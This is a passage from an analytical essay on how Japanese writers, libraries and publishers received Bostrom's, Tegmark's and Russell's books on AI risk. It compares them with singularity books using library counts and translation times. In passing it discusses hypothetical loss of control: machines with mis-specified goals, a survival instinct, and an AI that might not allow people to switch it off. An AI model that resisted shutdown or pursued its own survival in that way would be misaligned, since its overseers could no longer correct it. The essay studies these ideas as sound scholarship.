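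This does little to weaken Bostrom's argument. A machine could be highly intelligent in his sense while following rules that people wrote. His pi calculator, for example, never chooses its own goal. A powerful system that follows its given rules exactly is close to the case that worries him most. Nishigaki's worries are about people. He expects the powerful to use AI to avoid responsibility when decisions go wrong, and fears that everyone else will treat its output like the word of an oracle.

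Some Japanese readers came across the idea of superintelligence in a general book on AI ethics. *AIの倫理学* is the Japanese edition of *AI Ethics* by Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna. The title of its second chapter, on superintelligence, monsters and the AI apocalypse, uses the same katakana word for superintelligence as the title of the Japanese translation of Bostrom's book. According to the cover copy, the book gets beyond nightmare scenarios and answers concrete ethical questions, and later chapters deal with privacy, responsibility, bias and policy. The contents page lists a reading guide for Japanese readers, which would be a natural place to recommend the Japanese *Superintelligence*, but it doesn't name the books in the guide.

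Naoe Kiyotaka of Tohoku University, the lead translator of Coeckelbergh's book, also took part in a project that came closer to Russell's ideas. The project ran from October 2018 to March 2022 and was funded by a Japanese public research programme. Suzuki Takayuki, a philosopher at the University of Tokyo, reported on it in *人と情報テクノロジーの共生のための人工知能の哲学 2.0 の構築* ("Building a philosophy of AI 2.0 for the coexistence of people and information technology").

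Suzuki opens by noting a lively debate about whether people might build an AI better than themselves and lose control of it, but he sets the question aside. He classes superintelligence and mass unemployment as long-term, hypothetical problems that already get plenty of discussion. He thinks the neglected questions are what kinds of AI people can build soon and how to use them. His group interviewed AI researchers, many of whom still saw large obstacles to general AI. One of his examples of what was still difficult for AI, natural everyday conversation, became outdated when ChatGPT appeared eight months after the project ended.

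Even so, part of the project's philosophy is close to value alignment. Suzuki discusses the claim that no set of explicit rules can capture virtue, rationality or beauty. A colour that improves one painting may spoil another with a different subject, so nobody can score a picture by adding up its features. People learn virtue from examples. He connects this with the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to consider what matters in a situation and ignore the rest. For example, a self-driving car should go on a green light unless an ambulance is coming from the right, and such exceptions are endless.

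Russell's criticism of the standard model starts from a similar premise, but he and Suzuki draw different lessons. Suzuki concludes that AI will be poor at open-ended judgement, so a doctor should choose the treatment even if a machine reads the scan. Russell worries about what a very capable machine will do with an incomplete objective. Suzuki's advice is sensible for weak systems, but it gives less protection as they improve, because people will have fewer reasons to keep the doctor. Suzuki also suggests that neural networks might approximate the qualities that can't be written down by learning from examples. This resembles the hope behind inverse reinforcement learning, though he offers it as a way to make AI more capable.

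In July 2021 the project held a workshop on the risks of AI design and whether they are solvable. The two starting points given in its title were the "gorilla problem" and the "King Midas problem", names that both appear in *Human Compatible*. The gorilla problem is whether people could keep control of their future alongside more intelligent machines, or would end up like the gorillas in the English publisher's description of *Superintelligence*. The King Midas problem is about a machine that delivers exactly what someone asked for, as the god did when Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

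The workshop is good evidence that Russell's ideas had reached Japanese philosophers, but poor evidence that the Japanese edition of *Human Compatible* had reached them. That edition came out three months before the workshop, but Suzuki's group had been reading the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, in English since October 2020. Both problems also appear in the textbook, and Suzuki doesn't give a source for the terms.

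The speakers were Saegusa Ryo, an engineer who discussed the risks and rewards of AI from the standpoint of coexistence, and Naoe, who spoke on "multistability", the idea that one technology can come to have different uses and relations with people. Suzuki summarizes this as meaning that a relationship between people and a technology is unlikely to stay the way its designers planned it. Russell would agree that designers cannot count on their plans, but in his King Midas problem the surprises come from a machine doing its job well, rather than from users and circumstances as in multistability.

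Nakano Junji (2022), in *なぜAI・データサイエンスを学ばなければならないのか* ("Why do we have to learn AI and data science?"), is much more alarmed than Suzuki. Writing mainly for students in a Chuo University journal, he argues that intelligence is the weapon with which humans beat every other species, and that AI is the first thing that might surpass human intelligence. He thinks the time when people lose control of AI may not be far off.

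Nakano bases this conclusion on biology. He calls today's single-purpose systems "weak AI" and thinks "strong AI" would require adding a survival instinct. Random self-modification would make the result even more like a living thing. He believes engineers could build such a system, and that it would be a new species competing with humans. He would rather nobody tried, but unlike Kumon he thinks a halt is impossible, because people are curious and developers see short-term profits. He therefore proposes writing a "coexistence instinct" into the machine's objective, so that it aims at the survival of both humans and AI. He likes Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as a rule for individual robots, but points out that they don't cover the survival of AI as a species. He also wants people to monitor researchers and companies closely.

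Nakano left out references because he was giving a personal opinion, so we cannot tell what he had read, but his argument differs from Bostrom's. Nakano says that an AI without a survival instinct remains a convenient tool, while instrumental convergence implies the opposite. Tegmark's sheep-saving robot, for example, avoids the bomb without having such an instinct. If Bostrom and Tegmark are right, Nakano draws the line between safe tools and dangerous rivals in the wrong place. The coexistence instinct would also need careful wording, since a zookeeper AI also keeps humans alive.

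### Two presentations on the communications ministry's website

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has slides by two academics on its website. The slides show what kind of advice was available to officials, but not whether officials followed it.

Kurihara Satoshi (2020), an AI researcher at Keio University, presented the first set, *AI脅威論の正体と人とAIとの共生* ("The True Nature of the AI Threat Argument and the Coexistence of Humans and AI"), to a study group on information and communications law in November 2020. He separates AI that works as a tool, which included all AI at the time, from autonomous AI, which did not yet exist. He rejects the complaint that AI steals jobs, arguing that people take jobs from other people by using AI and that nobody accuses pocket calculators of stealing jobs.

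Kurihara does discuss control, first as a problem of complexity: large systems become hard to understand and steer, and he suggests using AI to manage them. His example is the flash crash, in which automated trading makes a market fall suddenly. Each trading program works as designed, but their combined effect is one that nobody intended. He also lists as problems biased data and AI that influences people's thinking without their noticing.

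Control is also an issue in a classification of weapons by autonomy. It runs from a pistol, through a "Roomba type" that follows its program even when that means pulling the trigger, to a "Terminator type" that works out its own way to achieve a given goal. Kurihara asks whether anyone would use a weapon without a guarantee of complete control. He regards groups of Terminator-type weapons as beyond human control, and unrealistic. Off to one side of the classification is a system that receives only a very general purpose and sets its own goals, with a label pointing towards "Super Intelligence".

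The same classification puts AI that lives alongside people at the Terminator level. Kurihara thinks a true companion must find its own ways to solve problems, and that same freedom makes the weapon hard to trust. Bostrom's and Russell's question applies to such a system, because it might have a slightly wrong goal and be very good at achieving it. The weapons slide raises the issue of control but not of the goal, and it doesn't mention any of the three books.

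The second set of slides, *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The proper relationship between people and AI"), is more about dignity. It is by Deguchi Yasuo, a philosopher at Kyoto University, and dates from 2025 or later, since it cites his work from that year. Deguchi fears that once people are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth, they may lose their sense of being irreplaceable as well as their jobs. He calls this "human unemployment" and blames a long Western tradition of basing human worth on what humans can do.

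Deguchi's alternative bases self-esteem on what people cannot do. Nobody can perform any bodily action alone. Riding a bicycle, for example, requires the bicycle, its makers, the road, oxygen and gravity. In his view, the true agent is a "WE" that includes the rider and all of these, and each person is an irreplaceable member of it. Machines can't take this away however capable they become, so he describes the resulting self-esteem as immune to the singularity.

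Deguchi says that AI's evolution is out of control, in the sense that its abilities keep exceeding its developers' expectations. One of his basic principles is that no agent can fully control another agent it depends on. Both ideas would alarm Bostrom, but Deguchi regards the lack of full control as a normal condition of acting together. On this basis he proposes a "fellowship" between people and AI in which neither may enslave the other. People keep a permanent right to take part in final decisions about their own lives, without having the only say, and an AI that brainwashes people or makes them dependent on it violates that right.

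This puts Deguchi at odds with Russell, whom he doesn't discuss in setting out the fellowship. The first of Russell's three principles is that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. Deguchi rejects any arrangement in which AI exists only to serve human interests and values, calling it a master-slave relationship. Japanese commentators could have explored this disagreement about what alignment should aim for.

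Deguchi's fellowship model gives AI a right not to be thrown away without good reason, but lets people withdraw that right from an AI that treats humans as slaves, and then stop using it or scrap it. Deguchi doesn't explain why an AI more capable than they are would let them. Russell's work is strongest on this question. His off-switch game tries to give a machine a reason to let people switch it off, and Deguchi's model would need something similar.

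### Which editions did they use?

Kumon cites the English edition of *Superintelligence* and gives its title in Japanese as *chōchinō*, the plain word, whereas Nikkei chose a katakana title. He probably used the English edition because there was no Japanese one yet. He cites Kurzweil in a 2007 Japanese edition and the historian Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* in Japanese, but its sequel, *Homo Deus*, in English.

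Kumon also relies on the 2015 Japanese edition of a book by James Barrat, an American writer who warned about superintelligence. He takes from it the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of general AI to the timer on a bomb. People who read only Japanese could therefore find a version of the argument that superintelligence is dangerous two years before Bostrom's book came out in Japanese.

The table compares what each writer used with the Japanese editions on sale at the time.

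| Writer | Date | Japanese editions on sale | Use of the three books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ataka and Yano | April 2016 | None | None, but Ataka names Bostrom and his institute |
| Kumon | August 2017 | None | Cites *Superintelligence* in English |
| Kurihara | November 2020 | Bostrom, Tegmark | None apparent |
| Suzuki's workshop | July 2021 | All three | Two terms from Russell, source not given |
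| Nakano | March 2022 | All three | None, and no references at all |
| Deguchi | 2025 or later | All three | None apparent |

The two documents that name Bostrom both predate the Japanese edition of Superintelligence. This suggests that the people most interested in his argument did not need to wait for a translation, and that its publication did not make him a standard reference for others. But with so few documents the pattern could easily be chance, and the later ones are mostly slides or opinion pieces, which cite few sources.

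A Japanese explainer video lists the translated *Superintelligence* among its sources, so at least one online writer used a Japanese edition. Others had less need of the translation, because much of the English debate, including Bostrom's 2012 paper, was free on the web by the time the online writer bioshok published a long Japanese document on AI risk in 2024.

Russell's ideas also reach Japanese readers through his textbook with Norvig. A Japanese edition came out in June 2026, with Matsuo Yutaka, a leading AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, among the translators. In the fourth edition, which Suzuki's group read in English, Russell and Norvig warn against giving machines fixed objectives. Students may now learn this from their course reading without hearing of *AI新生*, and a count of citations to that popular book won't include the textbook's influence.

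## Did the books draw less attention than earlier singularity books?

Library holdings do not support the claim that *Superintelligence* drew far less attention than the singularity books. Public libraries in northern and central Japan bought the translation about as often as they bought Kurzweil's latest book or Matsuo Yutaka's popular 2015 book on deep learning. They bought *Human Compatible* about as often as a 2016 singularity book by Murray Shanahan, a British AI researcher. There is no comparable count for the Japanese *LIFE3.0*. Sales figures are not available for any of these books, so the claim may still be true of sales. Japanese publishers did bring out the leading foreign singularity books faster.

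### The books on the other side of the comparison

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in Japanese in 2007 under a title that means "the birth of the post-human", without the word "singularity". NHK Publishing, the book company of Japan's public broadcaster, released a shorter edition in 2016 under a direct translation of the English title, by which time the word could evidently sell a book.

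The astrophysicist Matsuda Takuya named his 223-page shinsho *2045年問題* (2013) after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. "The 2045 problem" became a Japanese label for the singularity and its social effects. People often date the book to 2012, and it may have reached shops in late December of that year, but the National Diet Library dates it to January 2013 and Matsuda himself cites it as a 2013 book.

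Matsuda discussed the same subject in a 2014 conference paper, also called *2045年問題*, for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. He reports Kurzweil's forecast of conscious AI around 2029. He also expects a third wave of technological unemployment, after the Industrial Revolution and the factory robots of the 1980s, and thinks it will affect office workers as well as drivers. He offers an optimistic guess about the period after 2045, in which some people upload their minds and become immortal, and a pessimistic one, in which computers rule or destroy humanity as in *The Terminator*. He also cites AI researcher Hugo de Garis's prediction that people will build machines a trillion trillion times as intelligent as themselves, which will then wipe them out.

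So the singularity books did discuss the danger. Matsuda even has a version of the value problem. He thinks an AI would pick up its values from whoever raised it, as a child does from its parents. Westerners would produce an AI with Christian values and the Chinese one with a Sinocentric outlook, so Japan might need to build its own, with a "Yamato spirit". Unlike Tegmark, he assumes that this upbringing would work. Matsuda worries that military robots might malfunction, while Bostrom worries about a machine that works exactly as built. Matsuda's readers had therefore already seen the idea that AI might exterminate humanity, but not most of Bostrom's argument.

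Matsuo's *Jinkō chinō wa ningen o koeru ka* ("Will artificial intelligence surpass humans?") came out in March 2015. Its title is the question the singularity writers asked, but the publisher's description in the National Diet Library's record is mostly about deep learning, the technique behind the new systems at Google and Facebook. According to the description, the book also discusses what intelligence is and what a human being is. Matsuo was the only leading AI researcher among the Japanese writers in this comparison.

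Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* followed in February 2016, with a Japanese subtitle that means "from artificial intelligence to superintelligence". It fits the category of singularity books least well because its subject overlaps with Bostrom's. Shanahan, then a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, spends part of the book on what might go wrong if a very capable machine pursued a badly chosen reward. Some Japanese readers who bought the book for the word "singularity" may therefore also have read an argument about controlling AI.

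A second book with the main title *Shingyurariti* appeared in the same month. According to the National Diet Library, more than 50 researchers at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology describe their own work in it, including a smartphone that understands its owner's feelings. The book has little to do with Kurzweil, so counting singularity books by title gives too high a number, but the use of the word is a sign of how fashionable it was. No Japanese publisher seems to have used "control problem" in the title of an unrelated book.

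The last comparison book is an illustrated introduction to the singularity by Kozaki Yoji (the surname can also be read as Kanzaki). It came out in November 2018, a year after the Japanese translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so it is not really an "earlier" book. Its description raises the question of whether paradise or ruin lies beyond the singularity, then advertises photographs and drawings of self-driving cars, farm robots and care machines.

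Some of the supposed gap in attention may come from comparing three individual books with a whole genre. Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell had one translation each, spread over three and a half years. People interested in the singularity could choose from several Japanese and foreign authors at once, and each new book reminded booksellers and journalists of the others. The genre could easily have drawn far more attention than the three books even if no single singularity book drew much more than *Superintelligence*.

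### Public libraries bought Bostrom as readily as Matsuo

The National Diet Library's catalogue also lists some of the public libraries that own each book, naming 12 for *Superintelligence* and 5 for *Human Compatible*. These lists are incomplete, so the gap doesn't show that Russell's book failed beside Bostrom's. Half of the libraries listed for *Superintelligence* are in northern Japan, but none of those listed for *Human Compatible* are. It is hard to believe that every large library in the north failed to buy a book that nearly all those in central Japan bought.

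Even the longer lists include no libraries in western Japan. The National Diet Library names 11 libraries for Matsuo's book, all in the north or centre of the country. Yet in May 2016 Kyoto Prefectural Library put the book on its AI reading list, in the section for people who wanted to go deeper, and put an earlier book by Matsuo in the section for beginners.

A fairer comparison uses only libraries that recur across the lists. Six are in central Japan: the prefectural libraries of Toyama, Ishikawa, Fukui, Gifu and Aichi, and the Nagoya city library. Seven more are in the north, but only three of the books have usable lists for that region. The lists are undated.

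| Book | First Japanese edition | Central libraries (of 6) | Northern libraries (of 7) | Later Japanese edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | 2007 | No count | No count | 2016, shorter |
| Matsuda, *2045年問題* | January 2013 | No count | No count | None known |
| Matsuo, on deep learning | March 2015 | 6 | 5 | None known |
| Shanahan, *The Technological Singularity* | February 2016 | 5 | No count | None known |
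| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | November 2017 | 6 | 6 | 2025, two volumes |
| Kozaki, illustrated introduction | November 2018 | No count | No count | None known |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | December 2019 or January 2020 | No count | No count | None known |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | April 2021 | 5 | No count | None known |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Nearer* | November 2024 | 6 | 5 | None known |

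Bostrom's book is in 12 of the 13 libraries, and Matsuo's book and Kurzweil's newer one are in 11 each. Russell's and Shanahan's books are both in every library except Fukui's. A difference of one library is too small to mean anything here, but the holdings do show that large public libraries didn't ignore the books, at least Bostrom's and Russell's.

These library counts cannot show which book was most popular. Prefectural libraries buy widely, partly to lend to smaller libraries nearby, and a long, difficult book counts the same as a popular paperback if a library has at least one copy of each. Most of Japan's 3,000 or more public libraries belong to cities, towns and villages with tighter budgets. Their purchases and the length of their waiting lists would be a much better guide to popularity. Nagoya's is the only city library in the central group, and the catalogue counts all its branches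 as one library.

The National Diet Library lists recordings of Matsuda's and Matsuo's books but only printed editions of Bostrom's and Russell's, which is a small sign that Matsuda and Matsuo had a wider public. The recordings are probably for people who cannot read print, since the description of Matsuda's book comes from Sapie, a Japanese library service for them. Someone thought both books were worth reading aloud in full, but length may also have discouraged volunteers from recording Bostrom's, which is more than three times as long as Matsuda's.

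### University libraries and the figure of 219

In May 2026, CiNii, the joint catalogue of Japanese university and research libraries, listed 219 libraries with Kozaki's introduction, the largest number in this comparison. The counts for the English editions of Tegmark's and Russell's books were far smaller. Taken alone, these figures would make it look as if Japan had neglected both books.

| English edition | Libraries | Date of count |
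|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0*, Penguin, 2018 | 18 (earlier 19) | April 2026 (July 2024) |
| *Life 3.0*, Allen Lane, 2017 | 7 (earlier 6) | April 2026 (July 2024) |
| *Human Compatible*, Penguin, 2020 | 2 | October 2024 |
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Penguin, 2000 | 11 | May 2025 |

But most of the difference is probably due to Kozaki's book being in Japanese. It also belongs to a series of easy science introductions, which libraries often order as a set, and it has an electronic version. CiNii counts individual libraries, so a university with several can appear more than once. A fair comparison would be with the Japanese *LIFE3.0* or either of the other two translations, but there is no CiNii count for any of them.

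English editions can at least be compared with each other. The last row of the table is *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (2000), which Kurzweil wrote before *The Singularity Is Near*. Its Penguin paperback is in 11 Japanese university and research libraries, while the Penguin paperback of *Life 3.0* is in 18, although Kurzweil's came out 18 years earlier. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the gap is seven libraries, neither figure includes the American hardbacks, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was not the book that made the singularity famous in Japan.

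Only two libraries have the *Human Compatible* paperback. This is the lowest figure for any of the three books, though it excludes the 2019 hardback, which some other libraries may have. It fits the suspicion that Japanese academics who wanted Russell's ideas in English went to his textbook.

University libraries seem to buy a book while it is new or not at all, judging by the counts for *Life 3.0*. In July 2024 CiNii listed 19 libraries with the paperback and 6 with the hardback. By April 2026 it listed 18 and 7, so the total was still 25. The two copies of the *Human Compatible* paperback that CiNii recorded in 2024 are therefore unlikely to have grown to twenty since. Older books have had longer to build up readers, but Kurzweil's age advantage in the table is smaller than it looks.

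University libraries also buy heavily from scholarly publishers such as Misuzu and much less from shinsho publishers. If someone did look up the Japanese editions in CiNii, they might well find Russell's translation in more libraries than Matsuda's shinsho, even if Matsuda had sold ten times as many copies. A high count for Russell would show that students could borrow the book, but very little about general readers.

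### Sales are the missing evidence

Sales figures would answer most of this question, but none are available for the three books or for those by Kurzweil, Matsuda, Shanahan and Kozaki. Matsuo's book has a reputation as a bestseller, but there is no publisher's figure to confirm this.

The only firm sales figure for an AI book of the period is for Arai Noriko's *Artificial Intelligence vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks* (2018), a different sort of book. According to its publisher, Toyo Keizai, it sold more than 300,000 copies in Japan and won several awards, including a business book prize in 2019. Arai built a robot to sit university entrance exams, but it could not pass the exam for the University of Tokyo, the hardest in the country. She uses the project to explain what AI cannot do and to complain that many Japanese people read badly.

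Arai's book came out three months after the Japanese *Superintelligence* and cost about half as much. Its success shows that general readers in Japan were willing to buy a book on AI in very large numbers when Bostrom's was new. None of the three translations is likely to have sold close to 300,000 copies. But Arai dismisses forecasts of machines overtaking people, so her sales don't indicate how well the earlier singularity books sold either. If anything, they show that her book was more popular than those in either group.

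Publishers like to advertise high sales figures, at least on the paper band around the book, and don't mention low ones. The lack of a well-known sales figure for *Superintelligence* is therefore weak evidence that it sold modestly. Shanahan's book and Kurzweil's first Japanese edition also lack such figures, so this reasoning does not support the claim that they did better.

The next best measure would be reader registrations on Japanese book sites such as Booklog and Dokusho Meter, where members record what they own or have read. The sites display a total for each book, but comparable, dated totals for these titles are not available. The totals would also need correcting for age. Matsuo's book has been on sale for about twice as long as Russell's, so twice as many registrations would mean the same number a year. Yearly averages would favor Russell's book, though, because most books gain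 most of their readers early. The best method would be to compare each book's total two years after publication, which requires old copies of the sites' pages.

### Publishers moved faster for the singularity

The best evidence that the books drew less attention is the speed of translation. Shanahan's book came out in English about a year after Bostrom's but was in Japanese bookshops by February 2016, roughly six months after its English release. Bostrom's took 40 months to appear in Japanese, 21 months after Shanahan's, although by 2016 it was much more famous in English.

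Length explains some of that, since Shanahan's translation has 264 pages, but it does not explain Kurzweil's sequel. NHK Publishing released *The Singularity Is Nearer* in Japanese in November 2024, five months after the English edition. At 425 pages, it is well over a hundred pages longer than *Human Compatible*, which took 18 months. The comparison with Russell is a little unfair because by 2024 publishers were hurrying because of ChatGPT, but Kurzweil's earlier book had also been quicker, at about 16 months. These translation times are evidence of what publishers expected to sell. Publishers can be wrong, and Bostrom may have missed some readers whom a translation in 2015 would have reached.

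Bostrom compares better with Kurzweil when judged by later editions. The second Japanese edition of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came nine years after the first, and that of *Superintelligence* came after nearly eight. Kurzweil's publisher abridged the text for its new edition, while Nikkei reissued *Superintelligence* in full, in two volumes. Publishers do not usually reissue a book that nobody wanted the first time, although by 2025 the subject alone may have been reason enough.

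Bostrom's publisher, Nikkei BP, has since published more on the subject. In *AIは本当に危険？* ("Is AI really dangerous?"), on its book site, the former Google technology consultant Mizutani Kyohei recommends five books to people who are anxious about AI. The books cover topics from human extinction to the latest industry news.

The singularity also kept its place in the press. NHK Publishing, in a description of Kurzweil's sequel that the National Diet Library reproduces, calls him the highest authority in the world of technology and credits him with one correct prediction after another. One of the book's eight chapters covers dangers. Matsuo reviewed the book for the Nikkei newspaper, apparently in January 2025, according to Matsuo Lab's *Book Review “Singularity is Closer” by Ray Kurzweil*. So eighteen years after Kurzweil's argument first appeared in Japanese, the newspaper still asked a prominent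 researcher to assess it. One review doesn't measure coverage, and Bostrom may have had as many. But Nikkei's own book company publishes Bostrom and a competitor publishes Kurzweil, so the newspaper probably didn't choose the book to help its own sales.

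## What could explain the difference in attention?

Library holdings show no large gap between *Superintelligence* and the singularity books, so there is less of a difference to explain than is commonly claimed. But Japanese publishers translated the singularity books faster, the singularity genre as a whole was probably bigger, and few Japanese writers took up the argument about control. These facts may have different causes. For example, a high price can put off a shopper, but it doesn't explain why a professor who has thought about superintelligence writes about jobs instead.

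### Did the books arrive too late?

One explanation is that Japanese interest in the singularity peaked between 2014 and 2016, and the three translations came out too late to benefit. If so, a book about controlling AI should have attracted more attention in those years than afterwards.

The rush seems to have started in January 2015, 30 years before the date Kurzweil predicted for the singularity, when the Information Processing Society of Japan, an association of computing researchers and engineers, ran a special issue of its magazine on the subject. Tsukamoto Masahiko (2015) of Kobe University introduced the issue in *編集にあたって* ("From the editor"). He complained that the idea was fairly popular in the West and attracted large research budgets there, while in Japan few people knew of it and almost nobody funded research on it. The Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* had made the singularity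 slightly better known, but the public still didn't take it seriously.

Tsukamoto wrote that in October 2014. A year later, the advertising company Dentsu began a three-part series on the future of AI in its online magazine. In the first part, Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), Nitō Fumi guessed that far more people would react to the number 2045 than two years before, and that most of the change had come in the past year or so. He had no survey to support this, but the books being published fit his impression. In February and March 2016 alone, three books came out with "singularity" in their Japanese titles or subtitles.

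*Superintelligence* could have come out in Japanese in the middle of this. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* took about 16 months to appear in Japanese. At that pace, Bostrom's book would have come out in November 2015, the same month as Nitō's article, but Nikkei published the translation two years later.

Bostrom may have lost some readers because of those two years, but interest in AI had not collapsed by the end of 2017, since Arai's bestseller on what AI cannot do came out three months after his book. Lateness is a better explanation for the other two books. *LIFE3.0* went on sale only weeks before covid-19 dominated the news, and *AI新生* came out during the pandemic, 19 months before ChatGPT. Low interest also partly explains the timing, because a publisher that expects few readers has no reason to hurry.

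One book about losing control of AI, James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, did reach Japan promptly. Kumon cites a 2015 Japanese edition, which is good evidence that the translation exists. The translator was probably Mizutani Jun, who later translated *LIFE3.0*. According to Macmillan's blurb for the English edition, AI will want to survive much as people do, and humanity may then face a cleverer, stronger and stranger competitor.

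Timing alone may not explain the difference in attention. Barrat's book made this argument in Japan before Bostrom's arrived, and Kumon used it, but it left no obvious trace in what later scholars and government advisers wrote. This is weak evidence, because there are no sales figures or library counts for the Japanese edition of Barrat's book, and many people may have read it without writing about it.

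### Competition from Japanese authors

By November 2017, Japanese bookshops already had books with "superintelligence" on the cover. In March 2016, Daiba Tokio published *人工超知能が人類を超える* ("Artificial superintelligence will surpass humankind"), with "singularity" in the subtitle. The publisher's description in the National Diet Library's record presents him as a robotics engineer who can tell people how to face the singularity.

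In July 2017, four months before the Japanese translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Inoue Tomohiro, an economist at Komazawa University, published *人工超知能* ("Artificial superintelligence"), with a subtitle meaning "what lies between life and machines". According to the description reproduced by the National Diet Library, the book is about the most basic question in the philosophy of AI, whether AI can surpass the human intellect.

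If these books drew readers away from Bostrom's, some buyers must have decided that one book on superintelligence was enough. The table compares the books, using the same six libraries in central Japan as before.

| Book | Japanese edition | Pages | Central libraries (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat, *Our Final Invention* | 2015 | Unconfirmed | No count |
| Shanahan, *The Technological Singularity* | February 2016 | 264 | 5 |
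| Daiba, *人工超知能が人類を超える* | March 2016 | 269 | 4 |
| Inoue, *人工超知能* | July 2017 | 316 | 5 |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | November 2017 | 717 | 6 |

Every library in this group that bought Daiba's or Inoue's book also has Bostrom's, so the earlier books didn't stop these libraries from buying his. More of them have Bostrom's book than Daiba's. But a prefectural library can afford all of these books, whereas a reader who had just bought a 316-page book on artificial superintelligence might well have skipped Bostrom's, which is 717 pages long.

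The books overlap less than their covers suggest. Inoue asks whether machines can surpass people. Bostrom argues fairly quickly that they probably can, and spends most of his book on what would happen next and how people could survive it. A buyer could have learned from both, but Nikkei's subtitle and short description did little to explain how they differ.

A more general problem with this explanation is that singularity books also competed with one another and still boomed. If anything, each one made the next easier to sell. Competition could explain modest sales of Bostrom's book only if buyers saw it as one more singularity book, published late, so this explanation depends on the one about timing.

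### Long books and short ones

*Superintelligence* is more than three times as long as Matsuda's shinsho on the 2045 problem. If format was the obstacle, Japanese readers who wanted the ideas would have learned them from short introductions, and a long book would have drawn more attention if it had been shortened.

NHK Publishing shortened *The Singularity Is Near* for its 2016 edition, evidently because it thought the book's length put readers off. Kurzweil's ideas had also reached people through Matsuda's shinsho, a short paperback for general readers. None of the Japanese introductions in this comparison explained Bostrom's argument about control in the same way, so anyone who wanted it in Japanese had to read a long translation of either his book or Barrat's.

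Price is a weaker part of the explanation. *Superintelligence* was cheap for its length, and its main demand on readers was time. *AI新生* was shorter but more expensive. Russell should therefore have found more general readers than Bostrom if length was the main barrier, and fewer if price was. Sales figures would help, but there are none.

Recent evidence is mixed. In November 2026, the *Asahi Shimbun*, a national newspaper, featured a shinsho by Okanohara Daisuke in its column on books that are selling well (*岡野原大輔「ヒトとＡＩ」*, 2026). The book compares human intelligence and cognition with AI and explains what AI can and cannot do.

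But the *Asahi* also reviewed Karen Hao's critical account of OpenAI, which runs to 600 pages in Japanese. Takaya Sachi's review, 好書好日's *「Empire of AI」書評* (2026), appeared on the newspaper's book site less than two months after the book. Reviews don't measure sales, but this one shows that length alone doesn't keep a translated book on AI out of the national press.

### A debate about jobs, industry and Japan's position

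The framing explanation is that Japanese readers may have mainly wanted to know what AI meant for jobs, business and Japan's place in the world. If so, they would have bought books on those subjects and been less interested in a philosophical argument about a machine's goals.

A clear example from the Information Processing Society's special issue is *シンギュラリティのもたらすビジネスインパクト* ("The business impact of the singularity") by Hiroguchi Masayuki (2015), a consultant at the office-equipment company Ricoh Japan. He accepts that a superintelligence will be born, that its effects will far exceed those of the Industrial Revolution, and that people disagree about whether this would be good. But he sees no point in debating whether it will happen, because the United States and Europe are pushing hard towards it. He therefore thinks a business should ask how to turn the harmful effects into opportunities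 and how to be in a good position when superintelligence arrives.

Hiroguchi writes mostly about economic harm. He expects engineers, designers, doctors and teachers to have less work, and companies that don't change to fail. He suggests that companies and nation states in their present form may disappear, but takes some comfort in having 30 years to prepare. He says firms can develop the core technology, supply equipment for it or apply it, much as they did in the early days of computers. He then describes the business opportunities in each industry, from self-driving delivery vans to algae that might make Japan an oil producer.

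He comes close to the control problem once, when he suggests that superintelligence may need regulation, as nuclear technology and genetic engineering did, and that people should discuss what kinds of development to allow. But his stated aim is to ensure that the technology is used properly, which leaves out the case where the danger comes from the machine itself. He also expects a superintelligence to develop a personality and demand rights, and wants a thorough debate about how people will live with it.

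Hiroguchi concludes that Japan has fallen behind. He compares it to India, which he says lost out to Britain in the Industrial Revolution and has trailed it for nearly 300 years. He argues that the singularity will be humanity's last revolution, so a country that loses this race will never get another chance. Contributing to the singularity should therefore, in his view, come before everything else, whatever the state of Japanese society or a company's results.

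Bostrom starts from a similar premise, that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a permanent lead, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson. If that project's machine has the wrong goal, everyone loses, including its developers, and a race makes this more likely because competitors have less time for safety. Hiroguchi's article shows how someone could take superintelligence seriously and still see no reason to slow down.

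His reading helps explain this. He lists three works by or with Kurzweil, as well as Matsuda's shinsho and an optimistic book about the future by Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler. *Superintelligence* had been out in English for only three months when he submitted the article, so its absence isn't surprising.

In the same issue, Tokuda Hideyuki (2015) of Keio University wrote about law and society in *シンギュラリティをめぐる論点* ("Issues surrounding the singularity"). Tokuda, who had interviewed Kurzweil for the broadcaster NHK, doubted that social institutions could change as fast as Kurzweil expected. He gave the example of robots on Japanese public roads, which at the time needed brake lights and indicators because the traffic law recognised only vehicles.

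Tokuda wanted Japan to revise its laws on privacy, intellectual property, product liability and medical devices, and to create a new framework for people and machines to work together. The proposals are sensible, and governments have since had to deal with most of these subjects. But they address society's slowness to accept useful machines, and leave out what a very capable machine would be trying to do.

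Nitō deliberately set aside the question of control. He wrote that opinions differ on whether AI will surpass people, and that this is a matter for the future. He thought industry could not ignore the threat from some of the world's most brilliant people spending enormous sums to test Kurzweil's hypothesis. On this view, a Japanese company should worry about Silicon Valley's research budget even if Kurzweil is wrong. That is good business advice, and it makes Bostrom's question seem like it can wait.

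The pattern continued after Bostrom's book was translated. Yamamoto Katsuya begins his review of Nishigaki's 2018 book by describing the public discussion of AI as a mix of hopes for efficiency and productivity and fears of unemployment and surveillance. This description fits what most of the scholars and officials wrote after 2017, as well as the success of Arai's book, which is about which human skills will still be worth having.

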